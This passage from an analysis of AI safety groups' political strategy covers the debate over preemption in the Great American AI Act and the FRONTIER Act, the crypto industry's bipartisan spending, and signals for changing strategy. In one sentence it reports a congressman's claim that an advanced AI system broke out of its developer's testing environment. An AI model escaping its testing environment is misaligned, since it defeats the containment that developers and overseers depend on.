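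Leicht's main example, the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, only partly supports his argument. Leading the Future's attack on Bores and the safety money in the race seem to have drawn each other in, and one race can't show how opponents would have treated ten smaller groups. Leicht also reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI. If so, heavy spending by either side can lose safety groups potential sponsors in Congress.

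The opposing view is that one well-funded effort, allied with the Democrats, would have more force. It would also have an advantage in negotiations, because a bill's sponsor has little reason to bargain with safety groups if the sponsor makes concessions to one and another attacks anyway. Leicht accepts that more groups would mean more fights among them, but thinks some competition would help while nobody knows which policy works best. He also admits that experienced political staff are scarce and won't take tactical orders from donors, so new groups would need to start well before the 2028 primaries.

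### A bargain over state laws

The dispute over the Great American AI Act tested these arguments on an actual proposal. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It offered safety groups federal rules and the industry preemption of state law.

The draft's safety provisions would require large developers to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, report incidents and hire outside evaluators licensed by the government's testing center. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center, compared with its current $15 million. It would turn the main safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

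In return, states could not, for three years, pass or enforce laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people and businesses used AI. California's law on disclosing training data would lose force without a federal equivalent, as would part of its law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.

Opposition began before anyone outside the negotiations had seen the text. On May 21 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trahan that they were "deeply troubled" by her talks with Obernolte (Tech Oversight, 2026). On June 1 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president is Public First's Brad Carson, announced advertisements in her district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* says the aim was to bring together constituents who supported AI guardrails.

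One of the harsh advertisements used footage of 1960s civil rights marches and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines connecting chatbots with a suicide and a school shooting. The Massachusetts columnist Keller, in *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*, noted that Carson was more measured in a newspaper essay, where he conceded that the draft preserved many state rules on AI already in use. Carson's serious objection was that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into a maximum, so states could not respond to new dangers in how companies build models.

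Other critics shared this objection. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On the day the draft appeared, a commission of House Democrats refused to support it (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, also opposed it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*).

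### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the safety provisions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes narrower preemption and a new emergency power.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire licensed evaluators | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
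| Main tools against a dangerous model | Fines and court orders | Fines, plus government orders suspending the model for 45 days, or 90 after a formal finding |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| End date for preemption | After three years | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |

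The July bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, called it the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Encode AI, which had joined ARI's petition against preemption, called it a step in the right direction, and Leicht thought it was "worth going for". Their comments appear in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Trahan's office, which had reason to select favorable comments.

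ARI was pleased with some of the changes but still had serious objections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson warned that preemption would start at once, while the market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop, so states would lose their rules before the federal replacements worked. The bill also let a company release a risky model if it judged that the benefits outweighed the danger, unless the government stepped in. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, pointed out that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, the ban on state rules could remain in force, because no clause tied the two together.

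It is unclear how much the advertisements contributed to the changes. The sponsors had published the draft to collect comments, and they resolved the main objection of Public Knowledge, which had offered to work with them. The week the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Still, ARI had bet that waiting would bring better terms, and within seven weeks the bill had narrower preemption and an emergency power, but it had lost the three-year limit and the whistleblower protections.

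The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after July 23 beyond its referral to two House committees. On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Trahan and Obernolte, asked House leaders to act immediately on AI legislation. In their letter, announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills.

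After the election, Trahan promised to make her bill stricter and argued that Congress should not wait for the 2028 campaign, because the next president will inherit whatever it builds in the next two years. Her bill may have a rival in the Senate. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

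### What each strategy would advise on the bill now

President Trump has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, so preemption is the part of the FRONTIER Act he is most likely to want. It is also the part that many of the Democrats' allies most want to remove. A group's advice on the bill therefore depends largely on whether the group hopes Trump will sign it.

A group allied with the Democrats would advise them to pass Trahan's stricter version in both chambers, if they can get past a Senate filibuster, and make Trump veto it. The Democrats could campaign on the veto in 2028 and pass the bill the next year if they won the presidency. State laws would provide the only binding protection until then, so this group would want preemption removed from the bill. Under this plan, the Republican sponsors would probably abandon the bill, and there would be no federal law before 2029.

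A group allied with the Republicans would advise keeping the July text, or something milder, and presenting it to Trump as the single national standard he has asked for. A Republican would be the lead sponsor and Trump would get the credit. But Democrats will control both chambers, and they may not want to give him a victory on an issue they hope to claim for their own party.

Groups that engage with both parties would also start with the July text but try to fix it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies independent auditing, has already suggested one fix, leaving state laws in force until the federal rules are ready. These groups would look for the few Republican senators needed to close debate, and they could promise campaign help to any whose votes hurt them politically. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need more Republicans in both chambers to override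 him.

A strictly nonpartisan group would give both parties the same analysis of what the bill would do and where it might fail in court. It could also help the Commerce Department prepare to license evaluators, which would shorten the gap that worries Carson.

Separate groups could pursue several of these plans at once, but some plans would interfere with others. Republican senators are unlikely to trust a request for compromise if they know that other safety groups are hoping for a veto.

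### How the crypto industry worked with both parties

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, shows what a group can achieve by spending in both parties. It has one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. In 2024 it spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary. It also spent about $10 million each to elect two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Gabrielle Giffords's gun-control group had endorsed a few Republicans, such as Pat Toomey, but Fairshake was active in so many races that almost any member of Congress could imagine being its next target.

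According to White, Fairshake spreads fairly small sums over races that its candidates would win anyway. This rewards loyal politicians and gives Fairshake an impressive record to advertise. It then spends heavily against a few opponents. When Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts".

In 2025 Congress took up the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on May 8, when it got only 48 votes. After further negotiations, the Senate passed it on June 17 by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, including Gallego and Slotkin. The House passed it in July by 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favor, and Trump signed it the next day.

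The votes show that a cause can spend millions of dollars against one party's senators and still win many of that party's votes, but the spending may not have caused the result. Some Democrats, such as Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, had worked on crypto legislation for years, the president wanted the bill, and no comparable network opposed Fairshake. Safety groups face Leading the Future and a skeptical president, and they are asking Congress to restrict a powerful industry, whereas crypto companies wanted rules that would help them sell their products.

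Fairshake's method also worked poorly in 2026. White calculates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates, and argues that much of its influence came from fear of its dominance. But crypto groups had helped several Democrats win primaries in safe seats, which should give the industry some friends in the new majority.

### Why separate groups can look like one

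Shared donors are probably the hardest problem for a movement whose groups work with different parties. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that many of the field's leading figures still share donors and speak at effective altruism conferences. It quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a progressive senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

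An opponent who finds the same donor behind a neutral institute, a Republican super PAC and a Democratic one can describe all three as a single operation. Passing the money through a 501(c)(4) would hide the donor's name for a while but would look worse when a reporter found out. A conservative safety group would be more convincing if conservatives paid for it. Leicht thinks open disagreement among groups would also help, because the groups would look less like a coordinated campaign.

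Allies in one party may also object to work with the other. The letter to Trahan was about preemption, but it also identified Obernolte as a Republican and reminded her that she had been a strong supporter of the coalition's work. ARI's petition partners included local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive network formed to resist Trump. In the same months, Carson's other organization, Public First, was trying to elect Republicans. Keller saw little purpose in the advertisements beyond alienating an ally or warning off "anyone who dares work with Republicans". A Republican considering an AI bill could reasonably wonder whether a Democratic partner would face the same treatment.

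An individual's public statements can also affect a whole movement. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language. An organization can dismiss an employee, but it has no such control over volunteers, donors or partner groups. It can at least ask the staff who meet legislators to stay out of campaigns and avoid posting about unrelated party disputes.

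### Signs that a group should change its strategy

Staff and donors committed to a strategy can usually find reasons to continue it. A group could guard against this by agreeing in advance which events would make it reconsider. Several of those events should be visible by the end of 2028.

- Trump, or someone close to him such as Vice President Vance, says that he would support a compulsory testing law. Every group that can talk to Republicans should then concentrate on finding votes.
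- Sponsors reintroduce the July version of the FRONTIER Act almost unchanged, but no Republican signs on. That would suggest that Republicans now object to giving Democrats credit, and groups working with both parties should look for a bill with a Republican author.
- The gap between Democratic and Republican voters who want more regulation, which was 13 points in Navigator's October poll, doubles on the same question because Republican support falls. Groups that appeal mainly to Democrats should then ask whether their own messages are contributing.
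- Democratic leaders leave a testing bill without a vote through 2027 while their candidates go on taking safety donors' money. This would be an early form of party capture, and the donors should stop giving until a vote takes place.
- The Senate ends the 60-vote requirement. Groups that expect the worst danger soon would then have more reason to ally with a party that won the presidency and both chambers.
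- Republican offices that used to meet a neutral group start to refuse because of another safety group's advertisements. The neutral group would then need different funders, or would have to leave the joint campaigns that connect it with the advertiser.
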